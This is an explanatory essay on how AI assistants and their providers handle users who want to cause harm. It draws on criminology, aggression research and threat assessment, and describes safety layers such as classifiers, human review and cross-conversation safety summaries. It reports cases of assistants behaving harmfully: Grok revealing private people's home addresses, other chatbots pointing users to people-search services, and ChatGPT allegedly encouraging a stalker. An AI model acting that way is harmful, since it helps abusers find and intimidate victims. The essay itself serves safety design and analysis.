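# Designing assistant behaviour for users whose aim is to cause harm

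## Users who want harm, and what an assistant can do about them

Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and a few of those people mean to hurt somebody. The companies that run the assistants, usually called providers, forbid using them for this, and tend to classify harmful uses by the kind of act. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, describes usage policies that cover threats, harassment, terrorism and weapons development, among other things. Harmful uses can also be classified by motive, because some users hurt people as a means to something else, most often money, while others want the harm itself.

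Two people might use exactly the same words to ask an assistant for a stranger's home address. One collects addresses and sells them to whoever pays. The other wants to frighten the woman who lives there. The seller's aim doesn't depend on anything bad happening to her, but the other user's does.

The example is realistic. Sherman (2026) writes in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, that violent people have for decades found their victims through data brokers, companies that gather public records, link them to a name and sell the result, often for a few dollars. Assistants can make this search faster. In December 2025, Dupré reported on the technology site Futurism that xAI's Grok gave out private people's home addresses in reply to little more than a name. Given 33 names, Grok returned a correct current home address for at least ten.

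Sherman then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four declined. But when asked where else to look, Gemini named particular search services at once, and ChatGPT named some after one more question. Sherman never gave a target's name, so the test is little evidence of how the four would treat a user who had one. In a later test by Novak, at Gizmodo, ChatGPT gave out an address and phone numbers, while Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give a phone number. A user refused by one product can try another. Criminologists use the term displacement for this kind of move, in which a blocked person switches to another tool, target, place or method.

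### Three roles that harm can play

A harm-indifferent user wants something other than harm and accepts that someone will suffer as a side effect. For example, a scammer who empties a pensioner's account wants the money and would be just as happy if the pensioner never noticed.

Harm is a means when a user's plan depends on it. An extortionist, for example, wants money but needs the victim to be afraid, because a victim who isn't afraid doesn't pay.

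A harm-seeking user wants another person's suffering, injury or death as an end in itself, as in revenge, cruelty or massacre.

Two thought experiments separate the roles. If the victim felt nothing and came to no harm, the scam would still work but the extortion would fail. If somebody gave the user the money for free, the scammer and the extortionist could both stop, but the person who wants revenge would have no reason to, since they were never after money. This matters to a designer because a harm-indifferent user can, at least in principle, accept a harmless substitute. It is much less clear what anyone could offer a harm-seeking user instead, unless the wish for harm rests on something else, such as a humiliation that the person wants acknowledged.

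A person can have several motives at once, and those motives can change. An extortionist, for example, may come to enjoy his victims' fear. The roles therefore describe what a person wants at a given moment, not a permanent type of person. Criminology makes a related distinction between instrumental offending, done to gain something beyond the act, and expressive offending, done for what the act itself expresses or satisfies.

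### Heated and planned

Users also differ in whether their intention to cause harm is heated or planned. A heated intention comes from a strong feeling and will probably weaken when the feeling does. Someone with a planned intention still has it a week later and has done some work on it.

People may plan carefully or act on impulse, whether they want money or harm. A man in a panic over rent due tomorrow may try a clumsy fraud tonight with hardly any plan, causing harm as a side effect. A creditor may threaten a debtor in a rage, using fear as a means to get his money. Someone who wants revenge may act within ten minutes or spend a year preparing.

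Five invented users cover the combinations that matter most for design.

| User | Role of harm | Heated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer, who cheats people out of their savings | Side effect | Planned |
| The neighbour, furious tonight after a quarrel | End | Heated |
| The ex-partner, preparing revenge | End, sometimes also a means | Planned |
| The harasser, who enjoys tormenting strangers | End | Planned, but loosely |
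| The teenager with a grievance, fixated on past massacres | End, if there is an intention at all | Slow to build, perhaps with no plan yet |

Some of these cases fit their categories less neatly than the table implies. The ex-partner may want the other person to suffer but also to come back or drop a custody claim, in which case frightening them is partly a means to an end. The harasser is calm but does little planning, since any stranger will do and the harassment may last only an evening. Even "intention" may be the wrong word for the teenager. Months of reading about killers may or may not be followed by an attack, and the teenager may not know whether they will carry one out.

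### Where a provider sets an assistant's behaviour

What any of the five gets back from an assistant depends on decisions at several layers, which different people make at different times.

Before any conversation, the provider takes a model that has already learned language from a large amount of text and trains it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. The model then tends to decline certain requests and help with the rest, though it sometimes fails to do so. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes misuse specialists working with the people who do this training. The specialists may suggest changes to the reward models, which are programs that score the model's answers during training. Anthropic also took advice on conversations about self-harm from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, partly so that Claude would neither refuse to engage altogether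 nor misread what the user meant.

Written behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set out which tendencies an assistant should have. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) groups the Spec's rules around five values, including harm minimisation. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version close to the old in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A bare request for an address is a difficult case. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote both as a statement of ideals and as training material.

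Once people are using the model, automated classifiers, which are programs that sort messages by kind, run beside it. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude, and each one looks for one kind of harm. When a classifier detects that harm, the system can add instructions to steer the model's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer entirely. The classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or obstructing too many harmless users.

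Human reviewers assess what the automated systems flag. At OpenAI, they read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or send it for closer investigation. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it.

Through account enforcement, a provider can warn a user, or close the user's account and any others they hold. OpenAI lets users appeal these decisions.

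A provider needs the later layers because the model often has little more than the current conversation to work from, while a reviewer may have weeks of history. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that model behaviour alone can't mitigate every risk.

### The responses

Refusal means declining to supply some or all of what the user asked for. A safe completion is a partial refusal that gives the harmless part and openly leaves out the rest. Persuasion means trying to change what the user wants or intends to do. Friction is anything that makes an act slower or harder without forbidding it, such as a warning or a wait. Ending contact means closing the conversation, or pausing or closing the account. Escalation means passing a case from the assistant to human reviewers, who sometimes pass it to someone outside the company. A referral is a report about a user that the provider makes to the police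 on its own initiative.

These responses don't all belong to the same layer. Persuasion has to come from the model, because the user is talking to it. A person has to decide whether to make a referral. Severity should also affect the choice. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), which presents a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system, observes that how much friction is worth imposing on users to prevent a harm depends partly on how serious the harm is.

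### The design problem

An assistant has only text to go on, so it can't hear a neighbour shouting or see an ex-partner parked across the road. Goldstein and Sastry say the likelihood of misuse depends on the model and on the person's skills, resources and intentions, all three of which are hard to determine. Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't reliably reveal their intentions, because anyone can type a respectable reason. In Sherman's test, ChatGPT offered more guidance if Sherman would say what the address was for.

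A request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after an hour of talk about taking revenge on someone, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier messages into account and gave it short, temporary notes about worrying things in a user's previous conversations. In OpenAI's own tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm. In tests across separate conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the figures show improvement but not how often the model still gets it wrong.

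Most people who sound dangerous are not. They ask about an attack in the news, write thrillers, study wars, or say they could kill their brother. Real attackers are so rare that even a careful detector will produce many false positives, wrongly flagging harmless people or messages as dangerous. Between July and September 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported users to law enforcement just over 200 times. That is a tiny number compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't show how many users were dangerous, or how many of the people referred were.

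An assistant's contribution to harm is usually measured by uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could do without it. Goldstein and Sastry argue that a system is of limited extra use to a bad actor if an ordinary web search gives the same result. Home addresses are a test case for this argument. Sherman grants that a search engine would also lead to the data brokers, but holds that every step an assistant saves makes the victim easier to find.

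An assistant may contribute more to a harm-seeking user's actions through encouragement than through information. The OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, concerns a man accused of stalking several women. Court documents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The entry treats the chatbot's role as pivotal, which is more than an allegation can support, and it doesn't establish what he would have done without the encouragement. Still, a test that measured only whether the chatbot's answers contained dangerous facts would have missed the alleged encouragement.

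A response that works on one of the five users may have no effect on another. A refusal delays the scammer by a few minutes and perhaps makes them switch to another product. A delay until morning might be enough for the neighbour, but the ex-partner has already waited for weeks. An indignant lecture could be the reaction the harasser wanted. Closing the teenager's account might break the fixation, but it might also confirm the grievance and remove the one place where somebody could have noticed. These are guesses based on the users' motives, and some may be wrong.

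Providers can avoid some of the guessing about users' aims by restricting material for everyone. Under measures OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when it is available elsewhere. The limits apply, in OpenAI's words, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A teenager who asks about attacks gets less to dwell on, and nobody has to decide whether that teenager is dangerous. Historians and crime writers lose some useful detail, although anyone can still ask how attacks affected communities or how to spot warning signs.

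The method doesn't work when the request is too ordinary to restrict. The ex-partner may only want a friendly message that will get a reply, and no provider is going to stop its assistant from writing friendly messages. OpenAI's October measures go beyond restricting material and also include two steps that depend on a judgement about the user. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times.

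## What criminology says about motive and deterrence

Since the 1960s, criminologists have argued about whether people who want to cause harm respond to threats in the same way as people who want money. Most of the evidence concerns legal punishment, which an assistant cannot impose. But a provider that refuses, delays, bans or reports a user is also trying to make harm less attractive or more difficult, so it helps to know whom such measures have deterred in the past, and why.

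### Chambliss's typology

In 1967 the American sociologist William Chambliss argued that punishment deters some offences better than others. He classed most property crime as instrumental and crimes of passion as often expressive. He also distinguished offenders with a high commitment to crime as a way of life from those with a low one, which gives four types. Thomas and Williams, whose early-1970s monograph *Deterrence of Crime* revised the scheme, report that Chambliss concluded punishment is most likely to deter instrumental acts and least likely to deter expressive ones, whatever the offender's commitment.

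Thomas and Williams kept the four types but redefined commitment as how strongly a person feels about the act, how far they put it ahead of the alternatives, and how much it is part of their idea of who they are. Chambliss had counted most murderers as having low commitment because few of them make a living from crime. Under the revised definition, a man who feels he has no choice but to fight, because his friends expect him to answer an insult with his fists, is highly committed to that fight.

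| Type of act | Examples in the revised scheme | Chambliss's prediction | Revised prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental, low commitment | Most white-collar crime, amateur theft | Easier to deter | Easiest to deter |
| Expressive, low commitment | Many statutory rapes | Harder to deter | Second easiest |
| Instrumental, high commitment | Professional crime | Easier to deter | Third |
| Expressive, high commitment | Many murders and assaults | Harder to deter | Hardest to deter |

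In the revised ranking, commitment matters more than motive. The neighbour, who has no lasting commitment to hurting anyone, should be easier to deter than the scammer, who cheats people for a living. The ex-partner has put weeks into revenge and may have built an identity around the grievance, so should be the hardest of the three to deter.

Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment, so they tested only the claim about motive. They asked 100 undergraduates how expressive six felonies were (homicide, aggravated assault, sex offences, robbery, car theft and burglary), then asked some of their colleagues, who gave much the same answers. To measure deterrence, they used four earlier studies that had compared each felony's frequency with the chance that it led to prison. If a felony was less common where prison was more likely, they took that as a sign that the threat worked.

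In the data from three of the studies, the more expressive felonies were harder to deter, with rank correlations of −0.76, −0.64 and −0.64. In the fourth set, from the sociologist Charles Tittle, the correlation was practically zero, at −0.04. Thomas and Williams suspected that this was because of Tittle's choice of statistic.

This is weak evidence. With only six felonies, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.83 to be statistically significant even on a lenient one-sided test, and none of these correlations did. Two of the four studies ranked the felonies almost identically, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

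The earlier studies were also poor guides to deterrence. Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence*, explains that such studies couldn't separate the effect of fear of punishment from the effect of locking offenders up, or show whether prison was reducing crime or crime was changing the use of prison. Bad record-keeping alone can also push the crime rate and the imprisonment rate in opposite directions, because the number of recorded crimes is the top of the first ratio (crimes per head of population) and the bottom of the second (prison admissions per crime).

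Chambliss's idea is plausible, but this test of it is not enough to base a product on. Keel's university teaching notes, *Rational Choice and Deterrence Theory*, report a clear link between preventive measures and less crime for offences committed for money, but "less conclusive" evidence for expressive violence. This gap in the evidence does not prove that nothing deters people who want to cause harm.

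### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

Later research has better isolated the effect of threats, though it rarely sorts offenders by motive. Nagin concludes that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, likewise ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about the effect of speed, since a person can rationally want to get a prison sentence over with.

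Most of the evidence gives little support to the idea that longer sentences deter crime. Adult courts punish most crimes more heavily than juvenile courts do, but a careful study of criminal histories in Florida found no clear drop in offending when people turned 18. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began taking gun crimes by people with felony records to federal court, where sentences were far longer, but this had no apparent effect on homicide. California's "three strikes" law did have some effect. Among people who already had two strikes and faced 25 years or more for a third, arrest rates were about 20% lower than in a comparable group. A randomised trial with people who owed court fines found that even a short spell in jail can be a powerful threat if it is nearly certain.

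Police presence has a more dependable effect. In Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by between 6% and 13%. The effect seems to depend on the offence. When German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but the change in fraud, which street policing does little to stop, was smaller.

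Nagin explains the advantage of certainty partly by the informal consequences of arrest. People who are arrested can lose their job and the respect of family and friends, even if the court is lenient, and those losses may be far greater than the sentence. The threat of arrest is therefore weakest against someone who has already lost these things or doesn't expect to live long enough to feel their loss.

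There is some evidence that threats can also reduce expressive violence. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called youth gangs to meetings and warned them that after any serious violence the whole gang would face every available legal penalty, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Gang shootings are often about revenge or status, so the violence may have earned members nothing, but the police were threatening the drug income they wanted to keep. Other cities copied the method. Nagin reports that evaluations have varied, that early claims of very large effects have given way to modest ones, and that it is hard to tell which of the many simultaneous measures worked.

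A threat may also backfire. *Crime* (Leroch, 2019), an encyclopedia entry on expressive crime, describes offenders who want to "make a statement" rather than to gain materially. Heavier material penalties may fail to deter them, and some may take the threat as a dare and offend more. A harasser who posts a screenshot of every ban as a trophy would be an example.

### Is wanting harm a separate kind of aggression?

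Psychologists have traditionally drawn a distinction like Chambliss's between hostile aggression, which is angry, impulsive, provoked and meant to hurt the victim, and instrumental aggression, which is calm, planned, unprovoked and meant to achieve something else. In 2001 Bushman and Anderson argued that this dichotomy had "outlived its usefulness" for describing human beings and should be abandoned.

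Critics objected that the traditional division of aggression into hostile and instrumental confuses what people want with how they think. An ex-partner who plans revenge wants to hurt someone, like a hostile aggressor, but plans it, like an instrumental one, and so fits neither category. Conversely, Anderson and Huesmann (2003) point out in *Human Aggression* that people who often use aggression to get what they want may come to do it out of habit, without thinking.

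Their other objection was that people act from several motives at once. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, respond by separating a person's immediate goal from their ultimate one. A robber and an attacker both intend immediate harm, but the robber's ultimate goal is usually money, while the attacker's is usually the harm itself. Even an angry attack may have a further purpose, such as stopping the other person from repeating a provocation. Anderson and Huesmann replace the two categories with four scales: how angry the aggressor is, how automatic the act is, how far the aggressor considered the consequences, and how far the aim is to hurt the victim rather than to benefit the aggressor.

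The last of these scales keeps the distinction that matters most to a designer, but makes it a matter of degree. The scammer is near one end and the harasser near the other. An ex-partner who wants revenge and also wants to win a custody dispute is somewhere in between.

Researchers who still defend a distinction between two types of aggression, now usually called reactive and proactive, accept that the types overlap. Berkowitz, in *Aggression Its Causes, Consequences, and Control*, holds that emotional and instrumental aggression have different origins and call for different methods of control. The review *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose* finds evidence of related but separate hormonal, genetic and neural mechanisms. *Are Proactive and Reactive Aggression Meaningful Distinctions in Adolescents?* cites statistical analyses of adolescents and adults that also support two types.

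Aggressive acts are easier to classify as proactive or reactive than the people who commit them. Studies that sort adolescents by their behaviour tend to find a group with little aggression, a group with reactive aggression, and a group with both reactive and proactive aggression. They tend not to find a purely proactive group, which suggests that young people who plan their aggression usually lash out as well. According to *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children*, the mixed group is typically about 10% of adolescents in the community.

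The ex-partner is still hard to place, because "reactive" and "proactive" describe how aggression starts and whether the person planned it, and an act of revenge can be both provoked and planned. *Beyond the reactive‐proactive dichotomy*, a study of school bullying by Runions, more usefully classifies aggression by whether it is a response to something unpleasant or a pursuit of something pleasant, and by how much deliberate self-control it involves. The four combinations are rage, revenge, recreation and reward, and they fit the neighbour, the ex-partner, the harasser and the scammer fairly well. The teenager, who may have no settled intention, still doesn't fit any of them.

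### People who enjoy cruelty

Recreational harm needs separate treatment, because a harasser who torments strangers for fun has no grievance that anyone could settle. Psychologists call the tendency to enjoy other people's suffering sadism. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether students who admit to this tendency on a questionnaire would act on it in a laboratory.

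In the first experiment, 71 psychology students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose to kill had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a converted coffee grinder. The grinder made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill, and the same number chose to help.

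Students with higher sadism scores tended to pick the crueller jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill bugs. The estimate was very imprecise, though, and was not statistically significant without adjustments for sex and fear of bugs. Among the high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who had chosen another job.

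The second experiment is more directly relevant to friction. Another 71 students played a computer game against a fictitious opponent they believed was real. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. The opponent always set the noise to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Thirty-two of them only had to press a button to deliver a blast, and in this group both sadism and psychopathy (roughly, callousness together with impulsive and antisocial behaviour) predicted stronger blasts. The other 39 had to count letters in several paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast. In this group, sadism still correlated with aggression (0.40), but the correlation for psychopathy was 0.22 and not significant.

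Buckels and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. When they took the other traits into account, the p-value for sadism was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and judging by its degrees of freedom, the analysis used fewer than 30 people. A correlation also doesn't show how many students the boring task put off altogether, which is what a designer would most like to know.

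Nobody knows exactly how common such motives are, because estimates vary with the question asked. The essay *What is malevolence?* collects several figures. In a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two. In a 2021 German survey, about 12% said that they take revenge for a serious wrong. A pooled analysis of 16 samples estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, or 1.2% when it is measured with a checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour.

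The survey figures don't measure how many people would hurt someone. "Some people" might mean war criminals or a former boss. A few respondents were probably joking, while others will have hidden what they felt, and *What is malevolence?* suggests that hiding is more common. But even if the figures are several times too high, far more people wish for someone's suffering than act on it.

### A simple model of the choice

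The survey questions about hell and punches both ask what price a person would pay to see someone else suffer. A simple model can set that price beside the other things a person might weigh:

U = g + s·h − c − p·F

Here g is what the person gains from the act, such as money, h is how much the victim suffers, and s is the weight the person places on that suffering. The effort involved is c, p is the chance of a sanction, and F is how severe the sanction would be for them. They go ahead if the total, U, is above zero.

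Most people have a negative s because hurting someone bothers them. For a harm-indifferent user s is zero, and for a harm-seeking user it is positive. The numbers below are invented, and only the comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Case | g | s·h | c | p·F | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer | 10 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ex-partner (s = 1, h = 10) | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Scammer, with 6 more effort | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
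| Ex-partner, with 6 more effort | 0 | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| Ex-partner who fears no sanction | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The same ex-partner, with 6 more effort | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The model can represent mixed motives, which were one of the objections to the old dichotomy. Suppose only 6 of the ex-partner's 10 points come from the other person's suffering and 4 from the hope of winning the custody dispute. If a court settles custody, g falls to zero, but U is still 1, so the ex-partner goes ahead.

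The model accounts less well for the effects of sanctions. It multiplies the chance of getting caught (p) by the resulting loss (F), so doubling either should have the same effect. Nagin's review contradicts that. Including the informal consequences of arrest in F could resolve this. Suppose p is 0.3 and a person who is caught loses 8 in standing and another 2 from the sentence. The expected loss is 3. Doubling the severity of the sentence raises it only to 3.6, while doubling the chance of getting caught raises it to 6.

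A more serious weakness is that the model assumes people make this calculation. The neighbour, shouting through the wall tonight, probably isn't calculating anything. The model can still represent the possibility that the neighbour's s will be much lower in the morning.

### What the model predicts

Under the model, friction can work on harm-seeking users. An extra 6 points of effort stops the ex-partner just as it stops the scammer, because effort lowers U even for someone who wants harm. Friction could fail if the person wants the harm badly enough, as some of the letter-counting students may have done, or if displacement to another tool brings the effort back down. Delay could work by lowering s instead. If the neighbour starts with the same values as the ex-partner, giving a U of 5, and s falls from 1 to 0.4 overnight, U drops to −1 without any extra effort.

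A lawful substitute for the gain should help with the scammer but not with the ex-partner. If the scammer finds a job that meets most of their need for money, the scam's value to them might fall from 10 to 4, and U from 5 to −1. The ex-partner's g is already zero, but a job could still help by giving them something to lose, which would increase F.

For the same reason, sanctions should fail on people who have no stake in the future. If a sanction means nothing to them, F is zero, so p·F is zero however likely the sanction is. Better detection then doesn't deter them, although it may still allow somebody to step in. The effort that stopped the first ex-partner doesn't stop the one who fears nothing. Leroch's point about defiance suggests that p·F could even change sign and become an incentive, if the person enjoys provoking a reaction. In Boston, the police looked for something that gang members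 did value and threatened that. A provider may be able to threaten little more than closing an account, which the user can often replace, and reporting the user to the police.

Under this model, appeals to sympathy deter some users but encourage those who want the victim to suffer. An assistant that describes what a victim will go through raises the user's estimate of h. If h doubles from 10 to 20, a reluctant scammer with an s of −0.3 drops from 2 to −1 and stops. The indifferent scammer stays at 5, and the ex-partner rises from 5 to 15.

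A little evidence supports this. *What is malevolence?* cites experimental work suggesting that sadistic people care whether the victim really suffers, and don't simply enjoy being aggressive. Buckels and colleagues didn't test the prediction, since nobody described the bugs' suffering to the students before they chose a job. If the prediction is right, the same paragraph about a victim's pain could stop one user and encourage another, so an assistant would need some idea of which user it was talking to before writing it.

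## Telling dangerous intent from talk

Someone who writes "I'm going to kill him" to an assistant is probably angry, but may not mean it or be able to do it. They may also be talking about a character in a novel or a misbehaving puppy.

Text shows what a person asks for, whom they name, whether they keep returning to a subject, and whether their questions are becoming more practical, but it is poor evidence of whether they mean what they say.

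### Harmless messages that look dangerous

Much violent talk is venting, which usually shows only how angry someone is. Dark jokes often work by sounding serious. Novelists may ask for a murder scene from the murderer's point of view without mentioning the novel. A historian, a reporter or a worried parent may want the same facts about a massacre as someone who admires the killer.

Some people are frightened by their own intrusive thoughts, which are unwanted, recurring and sometimes violent. A new mother who writes that she keeps picturing herself dropping the baby down the stairs is probably horrified by the thought. A crude detector would still flag her message because it contains a first-person thought about harming a particular child. A reply that treated her as a threat would confirm her worst fear about herself.

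Sorting such messages is hard even for researchers with plenty of time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs held 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model score each one, with the three preceding messages as context. They counted only the model's most confident scores as signs of violent thoughts, which left 133 messages. Two researchers then read all 133 and agreed that 82 (62%) expressed violent thoughts. For suicidal thoughts, the figure was 85%.

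Moore and colleagues had already revised the model's instructions many times, partly to help it tell role-play from sincere statements. Human readers also disagreed with each other. When three people labelled the same messages across all 28 of the study's categories, their agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect.

### How common violent thoughts are

Even sincere violent thoughts are weak evidence of danger, because so many people have them. In a 1993 study by the psychologists Kenrick and Sheets, 68% of American undergraduates said they had thought at least once about killing someone. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, which tests a questionnaire on violent thoughts, cites that figure and a Swiss study of young people in which 36% had thought about taking violent revenge and 37% about humiliating someone they despised.

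Crabb found in *The material culture of homicidal fantasies* that students' fantasies of killing mostly followed frustrating or threatening encounters with other people. The University of Texas at Austin (2005) describes a much larger study by the psychologist David Buss, with 5,000 participants, 375 of them murderers. Men and women differed more in what triggered such fantasies than in whether they had them. Among men who had thought about murdering their partner, 54% had the thought because she had ended the relationship. A violent thought after a break-up therefore does little to distinguish an ex-partner who is planning revenge from one who is merely miserable.

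For many people, violent thoughts fade with age. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,555 people who had started primary school in Zurich in 2004. Their violent thoughts became less frequent between ages 17 and 20, and among men they declined further by 24. But people who had more of these thoughts than their peers at 17 tended to have more at 20 as well. Eisner and colleagues note that a persistent preoccupation with grievance and killing is common among convicted murderers and school shooters, and that a widely used clinical tool for assessing violence risk includes an item on violent thoughts. How long violent thoughts last may therefore be more informative about risk than whether a person has ever had them.

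Far fewer people plan a murder than think about one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, asked 5,726 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18 about the previous six months. In a school of 1,000 pupils, their results would mean 99 who had thought about murdering someone, 28 who had planned it, 13 who had prepared for it and 6 who had attempted it. The drop from thought to action is more believable than the number of attempts. Six attempted murders in half a year at one school is hard to believe, and some pupils answering the yes-or-no questionnaire may have counted a fight or been joking.

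### What threat assessors look for

Police forces, schools and employers use a method called threat assessment to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence, and what might stop them. Assessors look at what the person has said and done, and at what is happening in their life. They don't rely on a profile of the typical attacker, because researchers haven't found one.

An attack is often seen as the end of a path that begins with a grievance. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, an FBI study by Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), defines a grievance as a perception, accurate or not, of having been wronged. Many people resent a boss or a former partner, but in some the resentment crowds out other thoughts. A few of them decide on violence, begin to plan it, and then start to obtain what they need.

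The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues sorted the signs that someone is moving along this path into eight "warning behaviours". They didn't design the list for chatbots, so the last column below is a guess at what an assistant might see.

| Warning behaviour | What it means | What might appear in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions that become more practical |
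| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause | The same subject in one conversation after another |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as the successor of earlier attackers | Admiration that turns into comparison with oneself |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, to test one's own ability | Perhaps an admission |
| Energy burst | A sudden rise in activity connected with the target | More frequent messages about the target |
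| Leakage | Telling a third party, before an attack, of the intention to carry it out | A statement to the assistant, or an account of telling a friend |
| Last resort | Desperation, and a belief that only violence is left | Talk of having no choice or no time |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police | A request for help with wording one |

Most of the signs involve change, so a single message can't show them. A question about a past massacre means little by itself, but it means more if the same user has spent a month praising the killer and has started to describe their own school in the same terms.

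People who intend violence may also be suicidal. In the FBI study, 30 of the 63 attackers had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour before the attack. One user in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues read believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, wrote about killing its employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A system that classified each message as either self-harm or harm to others could miss one of the two risks in such a case.

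### How often attackers showed what they intended

Silver and colleagues worked mainly from police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, leaving out attacks that seemed spontaneous. At least 79% of the attackers had a grievance. The researchers could tell how long the planning took in 34 cases, and in 26 of those the attacker had spent a week or more on it. Overall, 56% of the attackers leaked their intent, including seven of the eight who were under 18 and 51% of the adults.

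The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people whose attacks between 2016 and 2020 each injured or killed at least three people. Of these attackers, 66% had said, written or drawn something threatening or otherwise concerning beforehand, and the figure rises to 76% when worrying behaviour is included. These categories are broader than leakage, since they include hate speech and disturbing remarks that revealed no plan. Only 42% of the attackers (76 of 180) had threatened to harm anyone, directly or indirectly.

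Threats also often lacked detail. Of the 41 attackers who had threatened their eventual target, 16 said where they would strike and 14 said when. An assistant or reviewer who waited for a named victim, a place and a date would have missed most of these attackers. OpenAI allows for this when it decides whether to contact the police, reasoning that a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

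It is unclear how well these figures apply to chatbots. Of the 22 attackers in the FBI study who threatened or confronted their target, 21 did so in person and only three in writing or electronically. People noticed worrying behaviour online in 16% of cases. An assistant might therefore see fewer warning signs than a spouse or classmate would, but it might also see more, because some people may say things in a private chat that they would never tell a classmate. Both studies cover attacks from before ChatGPT existed, so neither shows which is more likely.

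A more common mistake is to conclude that because 56% of the attackers leaked their intent, 56% of people who say such things will attack. Silver and colleagues had no comparison group of people who talked about violence and did nothing, and they warn against using their findings as a checklist or to predict who will become violent. The U.S. Secret Service also says that most people who show these behaviours never carry out an attack.

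### Notes that carry context between conversations

Since most warning signs are changes over time, an assistant that forgets each conversation will miss many of them. The temporary notes that OpenAI described in May 2026, which it calls safety summaries, are a partial remedy. They work in roughly this order:

1. A user says something in one conversation that suggests a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others.
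2. A separate model, which OpenAI trained for safety reasoning, writes a short factual note about it.
3. The system keeps the note for a limited time, apart from ChatGPT's ordinary memory of a user's preferences.
4. The user starts another conversation. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern there, ChatGPT takes it into account.
5. ChatGPT may then try to calm the user, withhold details or suggest something safer.

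Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that his ex-partner will be sorry she left him. On Thursday he asks for a friendly message that will persuade her to meet. Thursday's request looks ordinary on its own, and only a note about Monday's message could lead ChatGPT to treat it with caution. Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology, advised OpenAI on when to create such notes, how much of the past they should cover and how long ChatGPT should take them into account.

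OpenAI reported that its model improved on harm to others by 16% within long conversations and 52% across separate ones, but it didn't give the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative gain, the starting rate across separate conversations was at most about 66%, since a higher rate would have risen above 100%. If it means percentage points, the starting rate was at most 48%. Either way, before the change, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the test cases across separate conversations. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose, so this isn't the failure rate in everyday use.

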